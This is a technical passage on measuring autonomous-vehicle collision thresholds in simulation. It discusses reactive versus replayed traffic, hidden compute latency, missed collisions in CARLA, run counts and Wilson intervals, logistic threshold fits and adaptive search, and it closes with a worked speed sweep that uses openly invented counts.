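Collisions per run is a better measure, but only if every run stages the same single hazard. Otherwise, speed can change how many hazards the vehicle meets. Some benchmarks fix the duration of each run. In 12 seconds, a vehicle covers 100 m at 30 km/h and 200 m at 60 km/h, so it may meet twice as many hazards at the higher speed. Others fix the route, so a vehicle going twice as fast finishes in half the time, and pedestrians have less time to step out in front of it.

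The runs also have to differ in ways that matter to the stack, and they have to be fair, meaning that the scripted vehicles should not cause the accidents. Li and colleagues cite a test tool that produced 52 accidents in 330 scenarios, but these were only four distinct situations repeated with changes that should not have affected the stack. A manual review of another tool's output attributed 151 of 192 accidents to the scripted vehicles.

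### Traffic that reacts and traffic that replays

Many simulators fill the road with vehicles from a recorded drive. If these vehicles simply repeat their recorded movements, they can't respond when the ego vehicle drives differently from the car that made the recording.

In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much it matters whether the other vehicles can react. Their simulator, also called AETHER, rebuilds recorded drives as three-dimensional scenes and can either replay the other vehicles' recorded motion or let them brake for whatever blocks their path. They ran four end-to-end planners from the same starting positions in both kinds of traffic, which gave 656 pairs of runs. They counted a collision as the ego vehicle's fault unless that vehicle was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

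| Collisions in 656 runs | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic | Change in rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the ego vehicle's fault | 195 | 9 | −0.28 (−0.38 to −0.20) |
| The ego vehicle's fault | 113 | 139 | +0.04 (−0.02 to +0.10) |

With replayed traffic, most collisions were not the planner's fault. Nearly all of these were rear-end collisions in which the following vehicle kept to its recorded speed. The ego vehicle had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the two seconds before the collision in only 6% of them.

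The paper's abstract also states that replay under-counts collisions that the ego vehicle causes. The evidence for this is weak because the interval for at-fault collisions includes zero.

Li and colleagues did not vary the set speed, but the same mechanism would distort a comparison across speeds. Suppose the recorded traffic moved at 40 km/h and a replayed car follows 15 m behind the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle drives at 30 km/h, that car will hit it after 5.4 seconds, and a stack that stays in its lane can't prevent this without speeding up. At 40 km/h, the gap stays at 15 m. Replay would therefore add collisions at low speeds and could make faster driving look safer.

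*Apollo World* (2026) describes a similar comparison that Baidu's World Model Team ran using the stack from the company's robotaxis. In ordinary scenes, 92.3% of runs were collision-free when traffic was replayed and 98.9% when it was reactive. The team also tested dangerous scenes that had all ended in a collision under replay, and 93.7% of them passed with reactive traffic.

That second result could be as much a warning as an improvement. The stack was the same in both cases, so the other road users must have prevented the collisions. The team penalized these simulated road users for colliding during training, which encourages them to avoid even a badly driven ego vehicle. In one set of dense-traffic scenes, collisions with the ego vehicle occurred in 2.1% of cases when the other road users were set to be cautious and in 15.6% when they were set to be aggressive. If that setting changed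 during a speed sweep, its effect could easily outweigh any effect of speed.

A reasonable compromise is to script the vehicle that creates the hazard and let the others react. The scripted vehicle then presents the same danger at every speed and doesn't compensate for the stack's mistakes, while the traffic behind no longer runs into a vehicle that slows down. The reactive drivers still need to be realistic, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared AETHER's traffic with real driving.

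### When the simulator hides the delay

Some simulators pause the simulated world while the driving stack computes. In AETHER, each step covers 0.25 seconds of simulated time but took an average of 1.97 seconds to run with the planner UniAD. Producing the camera images took most of this time, while running the planner and transferring data to and from it took 0.65 seconds. The other vehicles stand still while the planner runs, so its plan takes effect as though it had taken no time to compute.

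On a road, a vehicle would travel 5 m in those 0.65 seconds at 30 km/h and 11 m at 60 km/h, so the pause gives the stack more extra distance the faster it drives. If computing takes up 0.65 seconds of the one-second delay in the worked cut-in, a simulator that pauses would raise the failure threshold from 52 to 75 km/h, with the time to collision fixed and braking at 5 m/s².

Detailed simulators often pause because they can't produce sensor data fast enough. The tester can correct for this by delaying each new command by the time the stack took to compute it. That time should be measured on the vehicle's own computer, since a powerful workstation may be much faster.

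### Collisions the simulator misses

A simulator can also fail to register that two vehicles have touched. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *ICSFuzz*, looked for such cases in CARLA 0.9.13. They started from collisions that CARLA did detect and changed the angle, speed and distance in small steps. After each run, they checked whether the boxes enclosing the two road users had overlapped without a collision report. They found 473 missed collisions in 36 hours.

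The table gives the share of the collisions they generated that CARLA missed.

| Scenario | Up to 36 km/h | 36–72 km/h | 72–108 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 13.6% | 21.3% | 24.1% |
| Following a bicycle | 31.5% | 35.2% | 31.3% |
| Pedestrian standing | 9.0% | 17.5% | 19.9% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 10.9% | 17.4% | 19.6% |
| Changing lanes | 6.6% | 8.3% | 10.1% |

In most of these scenarios, CARLA missed more collisions as speed rose. The bicycle scenario has no clear trend, and when the ego vehicle was following a car, the share of collisions missed fell back to 15.3% at 144–180 km/h. Fu and colleagues also list figures for junctions, but these are identical to the lane-change figures, probably because of a copying error.

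A detector like this could hide a real effect of speed. Suppose a stack hits a standing pedestrian in 45% of runs at 30 km/h and in 50% at 60 km/h. With the miss rates in the table, the simulator would report 40.9% and 41.3%, which are nearly the same.

An ordinary test would probably miss fewer collisions, because this search targeted cases that CARLA overlooked. Many of the missed collisions were light grazes, and the angle of impact had more influence than speed. The enclosing boxes are slightly larger than the objects inside them, so a few overlaps may not have been contacts, although CARLA's developers confirmed the faults.

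Testers can record the position and outline of every road user and check for overlap themselves instead of relying on the built-in detector. The check should also cover movement between time steps, as AETHER's does. At a closing speed of 50 km/h, two cars move 3.5 m relative to each other in a quarter of a second, so a brief contact between corners could fall between two checks.

### A specification for a speed sweep

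| Task | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Fix | The stack version and its settings, the simulated vehicle and its sensors, and the road surface. The rule that links trigger distance to speed. The other vehicle's speed or the closing speed, and its sideways speed or angle. The behaviour of the surrounding traffic. A steady ego speed when the hazard begins. |
| Vary | The ego speed, together with the distances that the chosen rule links to it. In a separate series, the closing speed at a constant ego speed. |
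| Measure | The gap, ego speed and closing speed when the hazard begins. The reaction delay in simulated time, including computing time. The braking that followed. Any contact, from the recorded outlines, and the impact speed. |
| Report | The number of runs and collisions at each measured speed, with avoidable collisions listed separately. The reference driver, and how the result changes if it reacts half a second sooner. Runs in which the stack slowed down before the hazard, and any runs the tester excluded. |

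## How many speeds and runs does it take to locate a threshold?

For a scenario like the cut-in example at the end of this section, a tester needs about ten speeds and 150 runs to locate a failure threshold to within two or three kilometres per hour. Most of those runs should be at the speeds where outcomes change from mostly safe to mostly collisions. A few runs at each of several widely spaced speeds are enough to find that range.

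### What a few runs can establish

Suppose a stack has no collisions in three runs at 30 km/h. Its true collision rate at that speed could still be high. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a rate estimated from a small sample, runs from 0 to 56%. It contains every true rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error for n runs is √(p(1 − p)/n). If none of the n runs ends in a collision, the upper end is

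3.84 ÷ (n + 3.84)

A stack that collides 30% of the time passes three runs in a row with a probability of 0.7³, or about a third.

| Runs, all without a collision | 95% interval for the collision rate | Chance of this result if the true rate is 10% | Chance if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0–56% | 73% | 34% |
| 5 | 0–43% | 59% | 17% |
| 10 | 0–28% | 35% | 3% |
| 20 | 0–16% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 60 | 0–6% | 0.2% | Almost none |

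Comparing two speeds takes more runs than measuring one. A tester needs about 60 runs at each speed to have an 80% chance of telling a 10% collision rate from a 30% rate, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Telling 10% from 50% takes about 20 runs at each speed, and telling 10% from 20% takes about 200.

With three runs at each of two speeds, even the most extreme result is inconclusive. If three of the six runs end in a collision and speed has no effect, all three collisions will occur at the same speed one time in ten.

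Three runs per scenario are nevertheless common. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) averages each driving model's results over three random seeds on 200 simulated routes. A seed is the number that starts a simulator's random choices, such as those for background traffic. Three seeds per route give 600 runs per model, which is plenty for an overall average but not for results on a single route. A speed sweep needs precise results at each speed, so it can't rely on the same design.

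### Why identical runs end differently

Repeated runs are useful in CARLA because the same settings often give different results. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 short CARLA scenarios ten times each with an end-to-end stack. In 96 of them (43.6%), the number of collisions or other violations changed between runs.

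One of these scenarios was a cut-in on a three-lane motorway. In one run, the other car pulled ahead and cut in, and a severe collision ended the drive. In another, the other car moved over while still behind the ego vehicle, which recovered from a lighter collision and finished the route.

In 217 of the 220 scenarios, two runs differed within the first three sets of sensor data, so the variation began while the simulator was setting up the scene. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, outcomes changed between runs in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The driving programs and scenarios also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the simulator's effect.

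*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains how such differences arise. CARLA runs on a game engine that divides its work among several processors. The order in which they finish can vary, which can slightly change the result of a calculation. Rounding errors repeat exactly when the order stays the same, so they don't cause the differences on their own. A time step that depends on the computer's workload can also change the result.

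In one set of tests, road users strayed up to 59 cm from their average path. At 50 km/h, a car covers that distance in about 0.04 seconds, enough to turn some of Autoware's closest near misses into collisions. The deviation stayed within 1 cm only when the computer was at most 75% busy and the run ended at the first collision.

The stack also adds variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) explains that in a small mobile robot, computing times fluctuate and messages arrive with varying delays, so the same test can pass once and fail the next time. The robot uses ROS, the same family of messaging software as Autoware.

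Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that discarding unstable results as simulator faults would usually be a mistake. They watched repeated runs of 40 unstable tests and saw physically impossible events in only one of the tests. In nine, the ego vehicle hit other vehicles in some runs but not in others.

Amini and colleagues also measured how much a single run can miss. Running each test once with Pylot, a modular stack, they found 19 tests in which the ego vehicle came too close to another vehicle. When they ran each test ten times and counted the worst result, they found 66. Ten runs give more chances for a failure than one, so the higher number isn't a better estimate of the collision rate, which has to be calculated from every run.

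### Fifty runs that are worth fewer than twenty

The intervals above assume that runs are independent. Runs that share a seed, a stretch of traffic or a trained model tend to have similar outcomes, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs.

*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reports MetaDrive runs of a learned driving program with different seeds, each tested on 50 episodes. On the easiest setting, the share of episodes that ended in a catastrophe ranged from 8% to 50% across seeds, with a standard deviation of 11.9 percentage points. If all episodes were independent, chance could produce a standard deviation of at most about 7 points. Each set of 50 therefore gave no more information than roughly 18 independent episodes. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment with the same configuration, the overall rates changed by 7 to 8 points.

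Collision counts are also weaker evidence when they come from overlapping moments of one drive. *MOVER* (2026) compares two versions of a planner that produced 29 and 18 collisions in 15,357 checks. If the checks were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time. They are not independent, because a single moment can count as a collision at several points in the future and successive moments come from the same scene, so the evidence for a real difference is even weaker.

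Suppose a tester in a speed sweep runs each of five seeds four times and sees no collisions. If all 20 runs were independent, the interval for the collision rate would be 0–16%. If runs with the same seed always end the same way, the tester has only five independent results, and the interval is 0–43%.

Using a new seed for every run avoids most of this problem. The tester can also vary details that would differ on a road, such as when during a lidar scan the other car starts to move. If several runs must share a seed, the analysis should treat each seed's runs as one group.

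### From collision counts to a threshold

The tester begins with a coarse grid of speeds, for example every 10 km/h from 20 to 80 km/h, with five runs at each speed. The grid should start low enough to include speeds at which the tester expects the stack to be safe. Where the collision share changes, the tester adds speeds halfway between those already tested and makes about 20 more runs at each speed in that range.

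A logistic curve then combines the results from all speeds:

P(v) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(v − v\*)))

P(v) is the collision rate at speed v, v\* is the speed at which that rate reaches 50%, and β sets how steeply the rate rises with speed. A fitting program finds the values of v\* and β that make the observed counts most probable. The fitted curve also gives the threshold for any other collision rate, such as v\* − 2.2/β for 10%.

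A bootstrap can supply the interval. The program draws a new set of runs at random from the original ones at each speed, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. After a few thousand rounds, the interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the fitted thresholds.

The number of runs needed depends on how gradually the stack fails. If W is the range of speeds over which the collision rate climbs from 10% to 90%, and N runs lie close to the threshold, the 95% interval is roughly

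v\* ± 0.9 × W ÷ √N

When W is 25 km/h, 100 such runs locate the threshold to within about 2 km/h, and 25 runs locate it to within about 4.5 km/h. Runs at speeds far from the threshold add little precision because their outcomes are nearly certain in advance, but they are still needed to check the shape of the curve.

A logistic curve always rises from 0 to 100%. It doesn't fit a stack that fails in 15% of runs at every low speed, perhaps because the stack sometimes predicts the wrong path, or one that has fewer collisions at 30 km/h than at 20. The tester should plot the observed failure rates alongside the curve and, if the two don't match, report the rates instead of a single threshold.

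### A study of failure boundaries

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, applied this kind of analysis to seven driving programs in CARLA. In most tests, they narrowed a gap or pushed an object further into the lane, and in two they changed the time between oncoming cars at a left turn. They didn't vary the ego vehicle's speed. Each test had 10 to 14 settings, with three seeds each.

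CARLA's driving score can reward a program for driving on even when it hits something. In one test, two parked cars leave a gap that narrows from 3.64 m to zero. When the gap was too narrow, a program called SimLingo drove on and hit the cars every time, yet it averaged 52.2 points, while the three programs that always stopped averaged 38 to 41.

Bulat and colleagues therefore fit two curves for each program. Commitment is the probability that the program attempts the passage, and competence is the probability that it gets through without contact. Each curve's boundary is the point where it crosses one half. Between the two boundaries, a program typically keeps attempting passages it can no longer complete.

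With the parked cars, TFv6 began to attempt the gap at 2.82 m and to pass cleanly at 2.84 m, so there was almost no range of widths in which it attempted the gap but made contact. HiP-AD attempted gaps from 2.19 m but passed cleanly only from 2.51 m. SimLingo and BridgeDrive attempted every gap, even the closed one, but SimLingo needed 3.38 m to pass without contact and BridgeDrive needed 2.90 m.

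The method for finding a boundary depends on the outcomes:

- If at least one setting has mixed outcomes, the boundary comes from a logistic fit, with a bootstrap interval.
- If every failure lies on one side and every success on the other, the boundary is the midpoint between the two neighbouring settings, and those settings form a bracket that serves as the interval. If a fit fails to settle on an answer, a bracket takes its place too.
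- If the curve never crosses one half in the tested range, Bulat and colleagues report no boundary. When all the outcomes are the same, they give a Wilson interval for the rate instead.

The bracket can look more certain than it is. The expert, a rule-based program that reads the simulator's true data, had a bracket of 3.02 to 3.26 m. The width of that bracket reflects the spacing of the tested gaps, not the number of runs. A program that succeeds half the time at some setting would still fail all three runs there one time in eight. The bootstrap also understates this uncertainty, because resampling three identical outcomes always gives the same three outcomes. The expert consistently refused all the narrower gaps, which makes its bracket more believable, but with three runs per setting many of the intervals are probably too narrow.

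In another test, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left enough room to pass, and the expert hit it in all 36 runs. Reporting a threshold from those results would be extrapolation. The Wilson interval only puts the expert's rate of clean passes in that test below about 10%.

Each setting also has a correct answer, either to go or to stop. Decision accuracy is the average of the share of clean passes where the program should go and the share of stops where it should stop. A program that always stops scores 0.5. The table covers the three tests in which stopping was sometimes correct.

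| Program | Stopped at a blocked gap | Waited when the gap in traffic was too short | Driving score | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 12 of 12 | 13 of 29 | 79.8 | 0.74 |
| TFv6 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 29 | 75.5 | 0.60 |
| PlanT 2.0 (first of three versions) | 3 of 12 | 0 of 29 | 72.6 | 0.56 |
| TF++ | 12 of 12 | 0 of 29 | 59.5 | 0.49 |
| HiP-AD | 11 of 12 | 0 of 29 | 70.4 | 0.44 |
| SimLingo | 0 of 12 | 0 of 29 | 63.0 | 0.28 |
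| BridgeDrive | 0 of 12 | 3 of 29 | 71.8 | 0.26 |

BridgeDrive has the lowest decision accuracy but a higher driving score than three of the other programs. The order at the top is uncertain because the intervals of the expert and TFv6 overlap.

Oncoming traffic was the hardest case for the programs and for the method. Several programs collided at long gaps as well as short ones, so their success didn't rise steadily with the gap. When Bulat and colleagues varied the speed of the oncoming cars, the fitted competence boundary for TFv6 was 2.87 seconds, but the interval ran from 1.54 to 6.61 seconds, most of the tested range. A fitting program will produce a threshold even from erratic results like these, but an interval this wide means the threshold is unreliable.

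The two curves would be useful in a speed sweep, although the boundaries give no information about ego speed. In a cut-in, one curve could show how often the stack starts braking while a collision is still avoidable, and the other how often it avoids contact. If both fall at the same speed, the stack is probably responding too late. If only the second falls, the stack is braking in time but too gently.

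Bulat and colleagues used the gaps in traffic that actually occurred, and excluded one setting in which the oncoming cars crashed into each other. A speed sweep should likewise use the ego vehicle's measured speed.

They also treat every run as independent, because CARLA can give different results with the same seed. In five runs of one setting with the same seed, the driving score was sometimes 53.7 and sometimes 32.2. But these runs were identical until a collision and differed only afterwards, so repeating that seed would have added nothing to an estimate of how often the program collides.

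All seven programs together took about 220 hours on one graphics processor. Twenty runs per setting would take nearly 1,500 hours, so Bulat and colleagues suggest adding runs near each boundary.

### Letting the results choose the next test

Bisection is the simplest way to concentrate runs near a threshold. The tester starts with a safe speed and a failing one, tests the speed halfway between them, and keeps the half with one safe end and one failing end. Five steps narrow a range of 60 km/h to less than 2 km/h.

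Binary search works only if the collision rate rises steadily with speed. Suppose the rate is 10% at 20 km/h, 70% at 30 km/h, 20% at 40 km/h and 90% at 60 km/h. A search between 20 and 60 km/h tests 40 km/h first, probably finds it safe, and continues upwards. It reports a threshold around 50 km/h and never tests 30 km/h, where the stack usually crashes. Autoware's swerve results had a similar dip.

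Bisection can go wrong by chance even when the collision rate rises steadily. At a speed with a 30% collision rate, at least three of five runs will end in a collision about one time in six. The search then discards the half that contains the threshold and doesn't return to it. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) addresses the same problem in lane-keeping tests, where the search looks for pairs of similar starting states with opposite outcomes. It describes outcomes this close to a boundary as unstable by nature, so the search runs each promising pair three more times, and ten more at the end.

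A more flexible way to choose which settings to test is to use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar settings have similar outcomes. It estimates the outcome at every untested setting and how uncertain that estimate is. After an initial spread of tests, the program picks the setting where it is most uncertain whether the collision rate is above or below the chosen level, runs it, and updates the model. In *Performance Boundary Identification for the Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Batsch, Daneshkhah and colleagues (2019) used a version of this model to find the boundary between success and failure for a vehicle approaching a traffic jam.

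Unlike bisection, the model can represent several separate ranges of dangerous speeds. *A Finite-Horizon Approach to Active Level Set Estimation* (Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor, 2023) develops a one-dimensional search for every region above or below a threshold, which is the right aim when the collision rate may dip as speed rises. *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation* (Shekhar, 2019) addresses expensive, noisy tests by dividing the settings more finely near the boundary than elsewhere. A model that assumes outcomes change too smoothly can still miss a narrow dip, so the initial tests have to cover the whole speed range.

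The rule for choosing the next test matters as much as the model. *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (2025) uses a Gaussian process to search for the most critical scenarios. This search tends to select settings that are likely to be dangerous, but locating a threshold requires testing settings where the outcome is most uncertain.

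When only speed and a few trigger distances vary, a two-stage grid is easier to check than an adaptive search and nearly as efficient. Adaptive search becomes worthwhile with more variables. For example, a full grid of 13 speeds, three trigger distances, five sideways speeds and four speeds of the other car has 780 combinations. At 25 runs per combination and five minutes per run, it would take over 1,600 hours.

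Fuzzing, by contrast, aims to find collisions quickly. A fuzzer changes scenarios repeatedly and keeps those that come closest to a failure, so the share of its tests that end in a collision depends on how well it searches. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several search methods against Apollo 7.0 on the same straight road, with 1,600 tests each. Their own method found 310 collisions on average, two existing methods found 302 and 266, and a reduced version of their method that changed scenarios at random found 123. The share of tests with a collision therefore ranged from 8% to 19% for the same software.

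Different starting scenarios can also change the number of violations a fuzzer finds, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, in which Yang, Zhou and Chen compared five fuzzers on Autoware and two end-to-end programs for more than 500 hours. If a fuzzer finds more collisions at 60 km/h than at 30, it may just have searched better at 60. The scenarios it finds are still useful for a sweep, where the tester repeats each one at chosen speeds and counts every run.

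### A worked sweep

In the cut-in from the previous section, the other car travels at 10 km/h and moves sideways at 1.5 m/s. The tester wants the stack's threshold at three trigger distances: the shortest at which the reference driver avoids contact, one 10% longer, and one 20% longer. At 50 km/h, these are 26.9 m, 29.6 m and 32.3 m. The reference driver could therefore avoid every collision in the sweep.

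The coarse grid covers seven speeds from 20 to 80 km/h at three distances, with five runs for each combination, or 105 runs in total. Every run has a new seed, and the cut-in starts only once the ego vehicle is holding the intended speed. At the shortest distance, the stack has no collisions up to 40 km/h, then collides in 2 of 5 runs at 50 km/h, 4 at 60 km/h, and all 5 at both 70 and 80 km/h. At the middle distance, collisions begin at 60 km/h, and at the longest distance the only collision is at 80 km/h.

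The tester then adds 20 runs at each speed near these changes. At the shortest distance, these speeds include 40 km/h, because five runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 43%. The counts below are invented but realistic for a stack that brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay that varies from run to run and averages one second.

| Ego speed | Shortest trigger distance | Collisions at that distance | Collisions at 10% more | Collisions at 20% more |
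|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 5.2 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 km/h | 11.4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 40 km/h | 18.7 m | 3 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 45 km/h | 22.7 m | 5 of 20 | – | – |
| 50 km/h | 26.9 m | 10 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 55 km/h | 31.5 m | 13 of 20 | – | – |
| 60 km/h | 36.2 m | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 0 of 5 |
| 65 km/h | 41.3 m | 18 of 20 | 7 of 20 | – |
| 70 km/h | 46.5 m | 5 of 5 | 13 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
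| 75 km/h | 52.1 m | – | 15 of 20 | – |
| 80 km/h | 57.9 m | 5 of 5 | 21 of 25 | 4 of 25 |

The sweep takes 365 runs, or about 30 hours at five minutes each. Amini and colleagues timed three CARLA set-ups at 1.5 to 12 minutes per run, which would put the total between 9 and 73 hours. Testing each distance 25 times at every 5 km/h step from 20 to 80 km/h would take 975 runs for all three distances, or about 81 hours at five minutes each.

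Logistic fits give these thresholds, with approximate 95% intervals calculated from the standard error of each fit:

| Trigger distance | Collision rate reaches 10% | Collision rate reaches one half |
|---|---|---|
| Reference driver's limit | 39 km/h (35–44) | 52 km/h (49–54) |
| 10% more | 56 km/h (50–61) | 69 km/h (66–72) |
| 20% more | Not located | Above 80 km/h |

At the longest distance, the stack collided in 4 of 25 runs at 80 km/h. The Wilson interval is 6–35%, so the collision rate at that speed is below 50% but may have reached 10%.

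The tester's report should give the full table of counts, the rule used to set the trigger distances, and the threshold speeds for both 10% and 50% collision rates. A stack that crashes in half of its avoidable cut-ins at 52 km/h already crashes in one out of ten at about 39 km/h. A tester who made only three runs at 40 km/h would have a 70% chance of seeing no collision.

The report should also state how much the threshold depends on the trigger distance. Adding 10% to that distance raises the one-half threshold by 17 km/h, although it gives the stack less than 4 m of extra room at 60 km/h. The choice of reference driver matters even more. If that driver reacted half a second sooner, the shortest avoidable distances would shrink, and the same stack's threshold would fall from 52 to about 20 km/h.
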